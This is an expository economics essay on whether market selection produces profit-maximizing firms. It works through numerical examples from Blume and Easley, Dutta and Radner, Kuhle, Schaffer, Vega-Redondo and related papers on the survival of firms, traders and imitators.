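Blume and Easley's first example has two firms and two goods, which we can call bread and cheese. From one unit of labour, the bakery makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 units of cheese, while the dairy makes 0.001 units of bread and 1 unit of cheese. If labour costs $1, then in the only competitive equilibrium bread sells for about $0.90 and cheese for just under $1, and both firms break even.

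Whether the economy gets there depends on how willing people are to eat more of one good and less of the other, which is measured by a parameter *r*. When the ratio of bread to cheese rises by 1%, the price of bread relative to cheese falls by about (1 − *r*)%. The fall is 0.5% at *r* = 0.5 and 3% at *r* = −2, where people want the two goods in fairly fixed proportions.

The mechanism is easiest to see without the by-products. Suppose the bakery made only bread and the dairy only cheese, and let *z* be the bakery's labour divided by the dairy's. The firms' revenues determine how much labour they can buy next, which gives

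next *z* = *z*^*r*.

Equilibrium is at *z* = 1. Suppose the bakery starts too big, at *z* = 1.5. If *r* is −0.5, *z* goes to 0.82, then 1.11, then 0.95, and the economy settles down. If *r* is −2, *z* goes to 0.44, then 5.1, then 0.04. In this case, the oversized bakery makes so much bread that the price collapses, and the bakery earns less than half as much as the dairy. The dairy then expands and makes so much cheese that the price of cheese collapses too.

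The by-products dampen this a little, because a bakery that also sells some cheese gains when cheese is expensive. With by-products, the economy reaches the competitive equilibrium if *r* is above −1.49. Below that, the equilibrium still exists, but the economy moves away from it.

For example, at *r* = −2, the bakery should have about 54% of the labour. If it starts with 60%, its share goes to 45%, then 66%, 39%, 75%, 35% and 80%, and then alternates forever between about 36% and 79%. Consumers are as badly off as if they had 15% less of both goods than in the competitive equilibrium in one period, and 27% less in the next.

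For *r* between −2.22 and −2.44, the cycle takes four periods instead of two. As *r* falls further, the cycle keeps doubling in length until the movement becomes chaotic, meaning it never repeats. The bakery's share then ranges from about 20% to almost 100%.

Both firms maximize profits throughout, at least in the model's sense, so the first half of the market selection hypothesis holds. But the second half, that the market ends up looking like a competitive equilibrium, fails. The price of bread differs from the competitive price in every period and does not converge to it.

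### How the wasteful firms win

In the first example, people get the wrong mix of goods, but no labour goes to waste. The second example adds two farms that waste labour.

| Firm | Bread per unit of labour | Cheese per unit of labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bakery | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dairy | 0.05 | 1 |
| First farm | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Second farm | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Neither farm would exist in an efficient economy. If 26% of the second farm's workers moved to the bakery and 74% to the dairy, they would make as much bread as they do now and 9% more cheese. At competitive prices, the second farm would lose about 6% of its money every period.

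When *r* is above −1.71, selection works as Friedman hoped, and only the bakery and the dairy survive. Below that value, the economy starts to cycle. As *r* falls further, the second farm becomes a permanent survivor at about −1.78, the dairy disappears at about −5.24, and the first farm appears at −6.28. At about −7.64 and below, only the two farms remain.

The farm can do better than the specialists despite being worse at everything, because it always has some of whichever good is scarce and so avoids their worst losses. If *r* = −2 again and only the bakery and the dairy operate at first, the bakery's share of capital doubles in one period and halves in the next, while the dairy's does the opposite. A small second farm would lose 16% in the period when bread is expensive and gain 62% when cheese is. Over the whole cycle it would gain 35%, while the efficient firms would only get back to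 where they started.

Blume and Easley point out that if the bakery and the dairy merged, a single owner would divide the money sensibly between bread and cheese, and the farms would vanish. Without that coordination, the two firms can't beat the farms. Even a new bakery that starts with a third of all the capital in an economy of farms can lose everything, although its technology would let the economy produce more.

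The examples require the goods to be strong complements. At *r* = −7.64, a 1% rise in the ratio of bread to cheese cuts bread's relative price by more than 8%, which is extreme for most products. The owners also foresee every glut but can't respond by storing bread, lending money or buying a share in the dairy. Real owners do all of these things. So the examples show that competitive equilibrium doesn't follow from the survival of maximizers, but we can't use them to judge how often real markets fail in this way.

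Other models of financially constrained firms give mixed results. Beker's *Are inefficient entrepreneurs driven out of the market?* (2004) also found that inefficient entrepreneurs can drive out efficient ones when financial markets are incomplete. But in his *Retained earnings dynamic, internal promotions and Walrasian equilibrium* (2008), where firms pay different wages depending on the promotion prospects they offer, growth from retained earnings pushes profits down to zero, and the competitive model describes the long run well.

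### What outside investors change

The cycle would disappear if people could invest in any firm they liked. An investor who saw that the bakery was about to lose half its money would put savings into the dairy instead.

Blume and Easley confirm that this works if all investors have correct expectations. The economy is then in competitive equilibrium from the start. But firms that would do badly never get funded, so competition has none to remove. The result depends entirely on investors' foresight, which anyone who doubts that managers are rational will probably doubt too.

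If investors disagree about firms' prospects, a weak firm survives as long as the people who believe in it have money. Selection then acts on investors, and a firm's survival depends on whether its backers get richer or poorer.

Mistaken investors can do well. In one example, a sensible investor always expects competitive prices, which would be correct if everyone did. A mistaken investor always puts 87.5% of savings into the bakery and the rest into a bad dairy that makes 20% less than the good one. With *r* at −3, the sensible investor takes over only if they start with more than 99.94% of the wealth. Otherwise their share ends up fluctuating between about 38% and 71%, and the bad dairy never runs out of funding.

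The mistaken investor survives partly by accident. When the sensible investor puts slightly too little into baking, bread becomes scarce and the bakery earns more than the dairy. The mistaken investor has most of their money in the bakery, so they gain more from this than they lose on the bad dairy.

The example is somewhat contrived. At the prices the sensible investor expects, the bakery and the good dairy pay equally well, so the investor's beliefs don't determine how to divide the money between them. Blume and Easley had to choose a rule for dividing it, and they note that similar rules can lead to the competitive outcome from any starting point.

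An investor whose forecasts were correct no matter what anyone else did would do better. In the model's examples, such an investor drives out people who keep funding bad firms. But forecasting this well requires knowing what all the mistaken investors are about to do. If one of them moves all their money to a different firm every thirteenth period, the perfect forecaster has to move money the other way at the same time. Blume and Easley think, reasonably, that assuming such a person exists begs the question.

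### Do accurate traders take over financial markets?

The case for selection is stronger in markets where people trade financial claims and there are no firms to fund. Sandroni proved in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) that traders who predict accurately drive out those who don't, provided that everyone is equally patient and chooses how much to save. Blume and Easley extended the result to a broad class of economies in a 2006 paper, which they survey along with related work in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008). Their version requires complete markets, in which people can bet separately on every possible event, and total resources that stay within fixed limits.

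A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how it works. One trader knows the odds and another thinks the coin is fair. Each divides their savings between claims on heads and claims on tails according to their beliefs. The price of a claim on heads is then the average belief, weighted by wealth, so if the traders start equally rich, a claim that pays $1 costs 55 cents. (*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a similar average for election markets, with weights based on the dollars each trader commits.)

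The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's grows by about 2% per toss on average. This rate is the Kullback-Leibler distance, a measure of how wrong a belief is:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020.

At that rate it takes about 109 tosses for the accurate trader to become nine times as rich. There is about a one in eight chance that the mistaken trader will still be ahead by then through luck. But in the long run the accurate trader ends up with all the wealth, and the price approaches 60 cents.

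Patience matters here just as it did for firms. In complete markets with bounded resources, a trader disappears unless they have the highest value of

ln(discount factor) − Kullback-Leibler distance

among all the traders. The one who thinks the coin is fair would therefore win with a discount factor of 0.97 against the accurate trader's 0.95.

If nobody has correct beliefs, selection can make prices less accurate. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and two equally rich traders put the chance at 50% and 70%. The price starts at 60 cents, which is correct. But the first trader's belief is slightly less wrong by the measure above, so that trader eventually holds nearly all the wealth and the price moves to 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about the standard models, in which selection favors the single most accurate trader, so opposite errors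 stop cancelling out.

The result can also fail when people can't make the bets they want. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders save by buying the same asset. One knows that it will double their money, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist therefore saves more, and the accurate trader has no way to bet against the optimist. The two start equally rich, but nine periods later the accurate trader has 2.5% of their combined wealth. Like the impatient owner, the accurate trader is doing what is best by their own standards.

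Bradford DeLong and three colleagues made a weaker argument for the survival of mistaken traders in 1991. They noted that overconfident traders take more risk and so can earn higher average returns. Suppose the same coin pays even money. A trader who puts 80% of their wealth on heads and 20% on tails earns 12% per toss on average, while one who splits it 60–40 earns only 4%. But the higher average comes from a few very lucky traders. The overconfident trader's wealth typically shrinks by 8% per toss, while the other trader's grows by 2%.

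DeLong and colleagues thought a few lucky traders could keep the overconfident group rich. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many traders, because in any real market the lucky ones eventually lose too.

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, gets a lasting mixture of disciplined and emotional traders more simply, by assuming that each type does better when the other is common. In one numerical case, the disciplined traders level off at 37.5% of the market. The lasting mixture depends mostly on this assumption, and because the model has no prices, it can't show that emotional traders benefit from having disciplined ones around.

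In *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026), a trader's fixed beliefs can still affect the price of very long-term bonds even as the trader's share of consumption falls to zero. All of the trader's errors count against their survival, but optimistic and pessimistic errors can offset each other in the pricing of distant bonds. As with the bakery and the dairy, knowing who survives isn't enough to know the prices.

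### Traders who learn

Real traders change their beliefs as they see more data, so later papers examine which ways of learning survive. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, finds that a single type of trader survives in the long run. A trader who dismisses a partly informative public signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian traders with no-regret traders. Bayesian traders start with a list of possible models of the market and give more weight to those that predict well. No-regret traders use algorithms that assume much less about the market and aim to keep their regret low. Regret is how much faster their wealth would have grown under the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight.

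As in Alchian's race, survival depends on performance relative to rivals. A trader survives only if their total regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. A no-regret trader can approach the best possible growth rate and still lose everything to a Bayesian whose list of models is finite and includes the truth. This happens because the Bayesian's total regret stops growing while the no-regret trader's keeps slowly growing.

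But if the correct model is not among those the Bayesian considers, the no-regret trader wins, however small the Bayesian's error. A Bayesian can also do badly if the market changes, because they may have almost ruled out the model that is now correct. Easley and colleagues suggest never letting the weight on any model get too close to zero, which does little harm in a stable market and makes it easier to recover after a change.

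These results are about the very long run. Suppose a Bayesian's closest model of our coin gives heads a 59% chance instead of 60%. A trader who starts with no opinion and learns the odds from the tosses will eventually drive the Bayesian out, but will need roughly 20,000 tosses just to make up for the early losses.

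## Dutta and Radner on why profit maximizers go bankrupt

Unlike Blume and Easley, whose firms never have bad luck, Dutta and Radner made earnings random in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999). They reached nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In their model, a firm that maximizes profit is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while many other firms have a chance of lasting forever.

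### A firm that can run out of money

The firm starts with some capital. Its earnings vary at random around a positive average, and its owner decides how much money to pay out and when. At any moment,

capital = starting capital + earnings so far − payouts so far.

If capital reaches zero, the firm fails for good.

Dutta and Radner defined profit as the expected value of all payouts to investors, discounted at the market interest rate. They rejected the discounted value of earnings as a definition because a firm maximizing it would never pay investors a return, since a payout adds nothing to earnings and brings bankruptcy closer.

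Take a fishing company that starts with $10 million and earns $2 million a year on average. The variance of a year's earnings is 10 (with money in millions), so the company loses money in about one year in four. The interest rate is 10%.

A dollar kept in the company helps it survive a run of bad years. When the company is almost out of money, one more dollar raises the expected value of its payouts by about $6.50. With $5 million in the bank, it adds $1.38, and at about $9.4 million it adds exactly a dollar. A dollar paid out is always worth a dollar, so the profit-maximizing company pays out nothing while it has less than about $9.4 million and immediately pays out anything above that.

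The limit comes from a quadratic equation. If *m* is average earnings, *σ*² the variance and *r* the interest rate, let *u* be the positive root and −*v* the negative root of ½*σ*²*x*² + *mx* − *r* = 0. Then the limit is

*b* = 2 ln(*v*/*u*) / (*u* + *v*).

Dutta and Radner also prove that there is a finite limit when extra capital raises earnings at a diminishing rate.

The limit on its capital dooms the company. Even at $9.4 million, it has about a 17% chance of going broke within ten years, and the risk is greater when it has less. Good years can't lower the risk any further, because the company pays out any money above the limit. Its chance of surviving *k* decades is therefore at most 0.83^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

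### Paying out less than the firm earns

Now let the company pay out a fixed amount each year that is less than its average earnings. If it retains *μ* a year on average and starts with capital *y*, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2*μy*/*σ*²).

A company that pays out $1 million a year retains another $1 million on average, so its chance of never going bankrupt is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Most of the danger comes early, because after a century the company can expect to have about $110 million, and luck will typically have raised or lowered that total by only about $32 million.

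| | Profit maximizer | Pays $1.5 million a year | Pays $1 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value of payouts | $20.6 million | $13.0 million | $9.3 million |
| Still alive after 10 years | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| After 50 years | 34% | 67% | 87% |
| After 100 years | 11% | 64% | 86% |
| Never fails | 0% | 63% | 86% |

The maximizer stops paying when money is short, so for about the first 12 years it is slightly less likely to have failed than the company that pays $1.5 million. The company with the best chance of lasting forever is a bad investment, because its payouts are worth less than the $10 million it started with.

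The companies may also fish differently. Suppose coastal waters yield $1.6 million a year with a variance of 5, and the open ocean yields $2 million with a variance of 10. An owner who cared only about survival would pay out nothing and always fish near the coast, where the ratio of average earnings to variance is higher. The maximizer also stays near the coast when it is nearly broke, but near its limit it chooses the highest average earnings regardless of variance, so it fishes in the open ocean. Selection could therefore affect what survivors produce as well as how much cash they hold.

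But if there is only one place to fish, the cautious companies may run their boats exactly as the maximizer does. They fail to maximize only in that they keep too much money. This limits the result's damage to the as-if claim, because an economist predicting the effect of a fuel tax cares more about how companies fish than about their bank balances. Dutta and Radner note that Nelson and Winter meant earnings when they wrote about profit, and that in a fully rational version of that theory the market would select maximizers.

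### Why investors fund firms that don't maximize

Cautious companies can still raise money if their expected payouts match what investors could get elsewhere. If the going return is $1.20 in expected payouts for each dollar invested, a company raising $10 million has to offer $12 million. The company that pays $1.5 million a year offers $13 million, so it gets its money, but the one that pays $1 million a year does not. No investor needs to have mistaken beliefs, as in Blume and Easley's examples.

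The going return would rise to what the best firms can offer only if there were enough of those firms to absorb all the money. Dutta and Radner think it more realistic that firms differ in productivity. Some money then goes to worse firms, and the worst firm that still gets funded sets the return the others must match. That firm has to maximize profit, but the better ones can fall somewhat short of their maximum and still match that return.

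In Dutta and Radner's own example of a survivor, the founder copies the maximizer's payouts but gives investors only 58% of each one, which is worth the required $12 million. A profit-maximizing founder would take the other 42%, but this one leaves it in the company, so there is probably money left if the maximizer would have gone broke. From then on, the company pays out less than it earns and has a chance of lasting forever. Investors get the market return, and only the founder gives anything up.

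Even if firms can copy better technology, Friedman's argument fails unless the copying is instantaneous. If anyone could copy the most productive technology immediately and without limit, investors would fund only profit maximizers. With any delay, firms differ in the meantime, and some non-maximizers still get funded.

### What happens with steady entry

Maximizers can become rare even though new ones keep replacing those that fail. Suppose 100 fishing companies start each year, of which 90 are maximizers and ten are cautious companies that pay $1.5 million a year. A maximizer lasts 47 years on average, so the number of maximizers levels off at about 90 × 47, or 4,200. About six of each year's ten cautious companies never fail, so the number of cautious companies grows without limit and the maximizers' share of all companies goes to zero.

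The cautious companies take about 650 years to outnumber the maximizers and about 6,000 to reach 90% of the total. If half the new companies were cautious, cautious companies would make up about 63% of the industry after a century. As in Alchian's account of pricing rules, the outcome depends on what firms try as well as on what survives.

The maximizer's average life is also very sensitive to the numbers. Starting from the limit, it is

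(*σ*²/2*m*²) × (exp(2*mb*/*σ*²) − 1) − *b*/*m*.

At an interest rate of 5% instead of 10%, future money is discounted less, so the limit rises to $12.9 million and the firm's average life from 47 years to about 210. Few industries stay the same for that long, so eventual bankruptcy may not matter much to anyone studying them.

The exponential in that formula also means that a firm can last much longer without departing far from maximization. At the original interest rate, a company that sets its limit at $12 million instead of $9.4 million lasts about 144 years on average, three times as long, and its payouts are worth only 5% less, though it will still fail eventually. If most old firms are like this one, economists who treat them as maximizers will be wrong about their reserves but nearly right about the profit they produce.

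### Why not put in more money?

The profit maximizer goes bankrupt because nobody refinances it, even though it still has good prospects. Friedman had made an exception for outside money, which makes a large difference here.

In *An optimization dichotomy for capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend strategies*, Renaud, Roch and Simard (2023) proved that, in a similar model, a value-maximizing firm either raises new capital every time it runs out of cash, and so never fails, or never raises any and is eventually ruined. It raises capital if an extra dollar is worth more to a firm with no cash than it costs to raise. For the fishing company that dollar is worth about $6.50, so its owners should rescue it every time unless raising a dollar costs more than that.

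Dutta and Radner accept that a maximizer might survive through endless refinancing. They reply that each rescue might cost more than the last, until the owners prefer to scrap the firm. That is possible, but then the firm closes mainly because of the rising cost. Their other reply seems better to me. Investors often can't tell an unlucky manager from a bad one, so they may do well to commit in advance to closing the firm if its losses reach a set amount.

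The cost of rescuing a firm also depends on timing. Xu, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon*, cite evidence that selling new shares tends to be more expensive when the economy is weak, which is when many firms need the money. They show that a firm expecting this cost to rise may do best to raise capital before it runs out. A profit maximizer that can do this is less likely to go bankrupt than the one in Dutta and Radner's 1999 model.

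### Takeovers

Cautious firms have a problem too, because those that survive tend to hold far more cash than their promised payouts are worth. After 50 years, a surviving company that pays its shareholders $1 million a year will typically have about $60 million in the bank. At an interest rate of 10%, its promised payouts are worth at most $10 million. Anyone who could buy the shares at that price and empty the account would gain roughly $50 million or more.

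Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of the model. They argue that a takeover can be expensive, partly because the buyer may lose the managers' knowledge, and that the threat of one may reduce the hoarding of capital without ending it. But any strict limit on a company's capital makes failure certain again. A company forced to pay out everything above $20 million would eventually go broke, although if it paid out nothing below that level it would last about 3,700 years on average. So takeovers cast more doubt on the claim that cautious firms can survive forever than on the claim that they outlive profit maximizers.

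### Is survival the right measure?

The maximizer's investors have little reason to object to its failure. They expected $20.6 million in payouts, compared with $13 million from the company that pays $1.5 million a year, and they keep what they have received when the company fails. They could even use that money to start another company. The model doesn't count these successors because it holds the number of new firms fixed each year.

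This is a good reason not to call the maximizers failures, but it doesn't save Friedman's argument, which was about the firms that remain in the market. It is harder to decide whether to count firms or wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which survival-seeking firms come to outnumber the maximizers, but the few maximizers that remain come to hold most of the wealth. Wealth probably matters more for predicting an industry's output.

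People seem to confuse profit with survival even when they are paid only for profit. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, gave volunteers a cash account that rose and fell at random and let them choose the level above which it paid out to them. They earned only these payouts, and kept them if the account went bankrupt. The volunteers moved decisively towards the most profitable level when it also gave a high chance of survival, but persistently kept too much cash in the account when profit and survival conflicted.

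Ordinary caution about earnings doesn't explain why participants kept so much cash in the account. Oprea's supplement to the paper shows that the typical participant could have earned more, with less variation, by keeping less there. Cash in the account was at risk and withdrawn cash was safe, so an extremely risk-averse person would have withdrawn everything at once and deliberately gone bankrupt. If real managers share this bias, new firms may well include the kind of non-maximizer on which Dutta and Radner's argument depends.

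There is a range of policies between the two extremes. *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) studies the best payouts when the firm must also meet a condition on the time of ruin. Hipp (2020), in *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models*, instead caps the probability of ruin. Dutta and Radner wanted to solve the reverse problem, finding the safest policy that still gives investors the market return, but did not know the answer.

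### A good bet that shrinks wealth

Expected profit and survival can also conflict in a firm that never pays anything out. Suppose an owner repeatedly stakes the whole firm on a gamble that returns +60% or −50% with equal chance. The average gain is 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply the firm's capital by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so over many rounds it typically shrinks by a factor of

√0.8 ≈ 0.894

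each time, a loss of about 11%.

After 20 rounds, $100 has grown to $265 on average, but the typical owner has less than $11, and only one in four has more than $100. If the owner stakes a sixth of the firm each round, the average gain falls to 0.8% a round, but the typical firm grows by about 0.4% a round, which is the fastest growth any fraction can produce.

The same arithmetic hurt the overconfident traders in the previous section. Blume and Easley conjecture that it also applies to firms, so that when profits are uncertain, selection favours decision rules with a higher expected logarithm of revenue. Such a rule would stake the sixth.

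The fishing company gets into trouble by paying out too much, and the gambler by reinvesting everything. An owner who staked a fixed $100 each round and took out the winnings would earn $5 a round on average, and losses would not compound, as long as the owner had enough money to cover a bad run.

### Everyone on the same ferry

In both cases, a firm that cared more about its own survival would last longer. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle 2015) describes a case in which even that doesn't help. Passengers choose between a well-maintained ferry and a leaky one. Rational passengers all board the good ferry, while irrational ones may board either. If the good ferry sinks, every rational passenger drowns, but some irrational ones survive on the other.

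In the model, exactly one option fails each round. Suppose the good ferry gets across 90% of the time and the rational passengers all take it. After ten crossings, there is a 35% chance that they are all alive and a 65% chance that they are all dead. Passengers who choose by tossing a coin do much worse individually, since half of them drown on every crossing. But if a million of them start, about a thousand will be left after ten crossings, whichever ferries sank.

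Kuhle proves that the rational type eventually dies out with certainty, while some members of every type that mixes its choices survive. The survival of the mixing types depends on having infinitely many passengers. With only a million coin-tossers, about one would be left after 20 crossings and probably none soon after. The rational passengers would have a 12% chance of all being alive after 20 crossings.

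The argument becomes more convincing if survivors have children who fill the empty places. Then the type that grows fastest in the long run is the one whose members take the good ferry 90% of the time, matching the odds, even though any individual would be safer taking it every time.

Kuhle's financial version replaces the ferries with investments. A fund closes if its return falls below some minimum, so each manager's safest choice is to spread the money across the whole market. If every careful manager does this, a bad enough crash closes all their funds. Managers who each bet everything on one randomly chosen asset fail more often, but a few of them will hold something that does well in the crash. An economist who studied only the surviving funds would find no diversified ones, even though diversifying was each manager's safest choice.

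## Schaffer on firms that gain by hurting their rivals

In Dutta and Radner's model, firms fail through their own bad luck. In an industry with only a few firms, a rival can also make a firm fail, because each firm's output affects the price the others get. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors*, used this to show that Friedman's claim about surviving firms isn't true in general. A firm that gives up some profit may hurt its profit-maximizing competitors more than itself. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than those competitors.

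### Two quarries

Suppose two quarries, North and South, are the only sellers of gravel in a town. The price of a tonne in dollars is 100 minus the total number of tonnes they sell each day, and each tonne costs $10 to produce. In the Cournot equilibrium, each quarry sells the amount that maximizes its profit given what the other is selling, and both sell 30 tonnes a day.

Now suppose North raises its output to 45 tonnes.

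| | North sells | South sells | Price | North's profit | South's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cournot equilibrium | 30 | 30 | $40 | $900 | $900 |
| North expands | 45 | 30 | $25 | $675 | $450 |
| South makes the best of it | 45 | 22.5 | $32.50 | $1,012 | $506 |
| South copies North | 45 | 45 | $10 | $0 | $0 |

The expansion costs North $225 a day and South $450. South can recover about $56 of its loss by cutting its output to 22.5 tonnes, but the cut also raises the price North receives, and North then earns twice as much as South.

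The gap between the two profits is always

(North's output − South's output) × (price − cost).

So the quarry that sells more earns more when the price is above $10 and loses more when it is below $10. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, use this formula to show that 45 tonnes is unbeatable. If North sells 45 tonnes and South sells any other amount, South makes less profit than North.

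In one thought experiment, a company owns both plants in a market and pays a fixed bonus to whichever manager makes more profit. Each manager picks the unbeatable output, the price falls to cost, and the company makes no profit. Amir and colleagues call this Schaffer's paradox.

A firm can hurt a rival at very little cost to itself. If North sells 31 tonnes instead of 30, the price falls by a dollar a tonne. South loses $30, but North loses only $1, because the profit on the extra tonne offsets $29 of the $30 that North loses from the lower price.

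Schaffer had already found the same effect in evolutionary biology, in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare newcomer with a different strategy can't displace it. Schaffer showed that in a finite population, stable behaviour is "spiteful", meaning that it lowers competitors' payoffs as well as raising the animal's own. In a very large population, by contrast, harming one opponent does almost nothing for an animal's relative position.

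### When relative profit decides who survives

Alchian's survival criterion was positive profit, an absolute amount. In the table, North's expansion doesn't threaten South by that criterion, since South still makes at least $450 a day unless it copies North.

Fixed costs can change this. Suppose each quarry also pays $500 a day in rent. When North expands, South loses $50 a day if it keeps selling 30 tonnes, but makes $6 if it cuts back to 22.5, so a profit-maximizing South just survives. If rent is $600, South loses money at any output while North sells 45 tonnes, although both quarries would make $300 in the Cournot equilibrium. South eventually closes, leaving North as the town's only quarry. With straight-line demand, 45 tonnes is also a monopolist's most profitable output, so North can keep its output the same and earn $1,425 a day after rent.

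A far-sighted profit maximizer might do all this on purpose. So the example is a better objection to the idea that surviving firms maximize each day's profit than to the idea that they maximize profit over many years.

Spite helps more directly when survival depends on rank. If a shrinking town can support only one quarry, or a bank will lend to only one, earning more than the rival matters more than the amount earned. If both can stay open and nobody compares them, North gains nothing from the profit it gives up by selling more than 30 tonnes while South holds its output fixed.

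The effect also shrinks as the number of firms grows. With *n* identical quarries, each sells 90/(*n* + 1) tonnes in the Cournot equilibrium and 90/*n* if all of them care only about being ahead. Caring only about being ahead therefore raises output by 50% with two quarries, 11% with nine and 1% with 99. With that many firms, profit maximizers behave almost competitively, and the two theories predict nearly the same price.

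Differences between products weaken the effect too. Suppose the quarries sell different kinds of stone, and each tonne South sells lowers North's price by only 50 cents. Under Amir and colleagues' formulas, a contest for rank still leads both to sell 45 tonnes, but each earns $1,012, compared with $1,296 in the ordinary equilibrium. The contest doesn't reduce their profits if neither quarry's sales affect the other's price.

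### Managers with goals other than profit

When South responds to North's expansion as profitably as it can, North earns $1,012, more than the $900 it made as a profit maximizer. This is a gain in absolute profit, so it doesn't depend on rank.

North is still not maximizing its profit given what South does. With South selling 22.5 tonnes, North could cut its output to 33.75 tonnes and earn $1,139. But if South expected this cut, it would sell more, and the two quarries would gradually return to 30 tonnes each. North does well only because South believes that North will keep selling 45 tonnes.

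An owner can make such a commitment believable by giving the manager a goal other than profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who choose their managers' pay before the managers compete. When firms compete by choosing quantities, each owner rewards output by more than it adds to profit. For example, North's owner could pay the manager a small share of a score equal to profit plus $22.50 per tonne sold. A manager who maximizes that score will sell 45 tonnes if South's manager, who knows about the scheme, maximizes profit.

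South's owner can do the same. If both owners choose their schemes this way, each adds $18 a tonne to the score, and each quarry sells 36 tonnes and earns $648. Both would earn more if both rewarded profit alone. But if only one owner goes back to doing so, that owner earns just $576, so neither has a reason to switch.

If firms compete by setting prices instead, the incentive is reversed. Fershtman and Judd found that owners of firms with differentiated products then reward managers for extra sales by less than those sales add to profit. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation makes price-setting firms behave more like a cartel and quantity-setting firms more like perfect competitors. Economists therefore can't repair the theory just by assuming that firms maximize sales.

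Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that in almost every game with continuous choices, and for almost every kind of bias, a player gains from having some amount of that bias if others can see it. In the quarry example, suppose North's manager overvalues each tonne by $1. North then sells about 30.7 tonnes, which by itself costs it 44 cents a day. But South responds by selling slightly less, which is worth about $10 to North. A small bias moves a player only slightly away from its best choice, so the direct loss is tiny, but the effect of the rival's response usually isn't.

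The bias need not come from a contract. Heifetz and colleagues give the example of overconfidence, where a player overestimates the return on their own actions. In their model, types with higher actual profits become more common over time, and the population settles on a positive amount of overconfidence. For two quarries with almost identical gravel, their formula gives nearly $18 a tonne, about what the strategic owners chose. This is a more serious problem for Friedman than spite, because selection here rewards profit and still doesn't produce profit maximizers.

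The argument depends on what rivals can see, though. If North's owner can secretly tell the manager to maximize profit, North gets the extra $127 a day from cutting back to 33.75 tonnes, so South has no reason to trust the published scheme. Heifetz and colleagues show in an example that some bias can survive when rivals observe it imperfectly, but they also cite related models in which profit maximization is stable if preferences are completely hidden. The argument therefore applies much better to public pay schemes and well-known managers than to private instructions.

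### Copying the most successful firm

Alchian expected firms to imitate successful rivals. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, worked out what happens when a few identical firms do this. Each period, some firms reconsider their output and copy whichever firm made the most profit in the previous period. Occasionally, a firm picks an output at random instead. As these random choices become rarer, the industry spends almost all its time at the perfectly competitive price, even if it has only two firms.

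Suppose both quarries sell 30 tonnes and earn $900 each. If North sells 45 tonnes by mistake, its profit falls to $675, but South's falls to $450, so South copies North and both earn nothing. If South later slips back to 30 tonnes, its profit rises from zero to $450, while North earns $675. An imitator compares its profit with its rival's, not with its own earlier profit, so South concludes that 45 tonnes was the better choice and returns to it.

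Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, explains why the industry ends up at the competitive outcome in the long run. If all the firms produce the same output and it isn't the competitive one, a single mistake can be enough to move the industry to the competitive outcome, while leaving that outcome takes more than one. Schipper also proved that in a Cournot market imitators earn more than firms that choose the best response to their rivals' output. In the quarry example, the imitator would sell 45 tonnes and the firm choosing the best response would sell 22.5.

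An economist who treats the quarries as if they maximize profit and take the price as given will correctly predict a price of $10 and sales of 90 tonnes. Yet neither quarry is maximizing its profit given the other's output, since either could earn $506 by cutting its own to 22.5 tonnes. An economist who knew there were only two quarries, and assumed that each maximized its profit given the other's output, would wrongly predict a price of $40. The first prediction is right because the quarries' failure to maximize profit happens to offset the error of assuming that they take the price as given.

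The town's customers benefit from that mistake, but customers don't always benefit. Schipper extended the result to shared resources such as fisheries. Suppose two villages send boats to the same lake, each boat's daily catch is worth $100 minus the total number of boats, and a crew could earn $10 doing something else. Imitation leads each village to send 45 boats, by the same arithmetic as for the quarries, and the crews then earn no more than they would have elsewhere. If the fish sell at a fixed world price, customers gain nothing either.

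Small changes to the model can undo its prediction. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, let firms remember at least one earlier period. Any output between the Cournot and competitive levels can then last, or 30 to 45 tonnes for the quarries. A quarry that remembers making $900 at 30 tonnes may return to that output instead of copying its rival.

Differences in cost cause even more trouble. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that with even the slightest difference in costs, the industry spends some of its time at every output that all the firms might share. Suppose North's cost is $9 a tonne instead of $10, and both quarries sell 45 tonnes. If North drops to 44, it earns $88 and South earns $45. South then cuts its output to 44 too, because it attributes North's higher profit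 to its lower output rather than its lower cost. Since real firms never have exactly the same costs, this looks like a fatal objection to using Vega-Redondo's theorem for prediction.

### What people do in laboratory markets

Apesteguia and colleagues then tested their objection in the laboratory. The competitive outcome predicted participants' behaviour well, although the theory behind the objection implied that it wouldn't.

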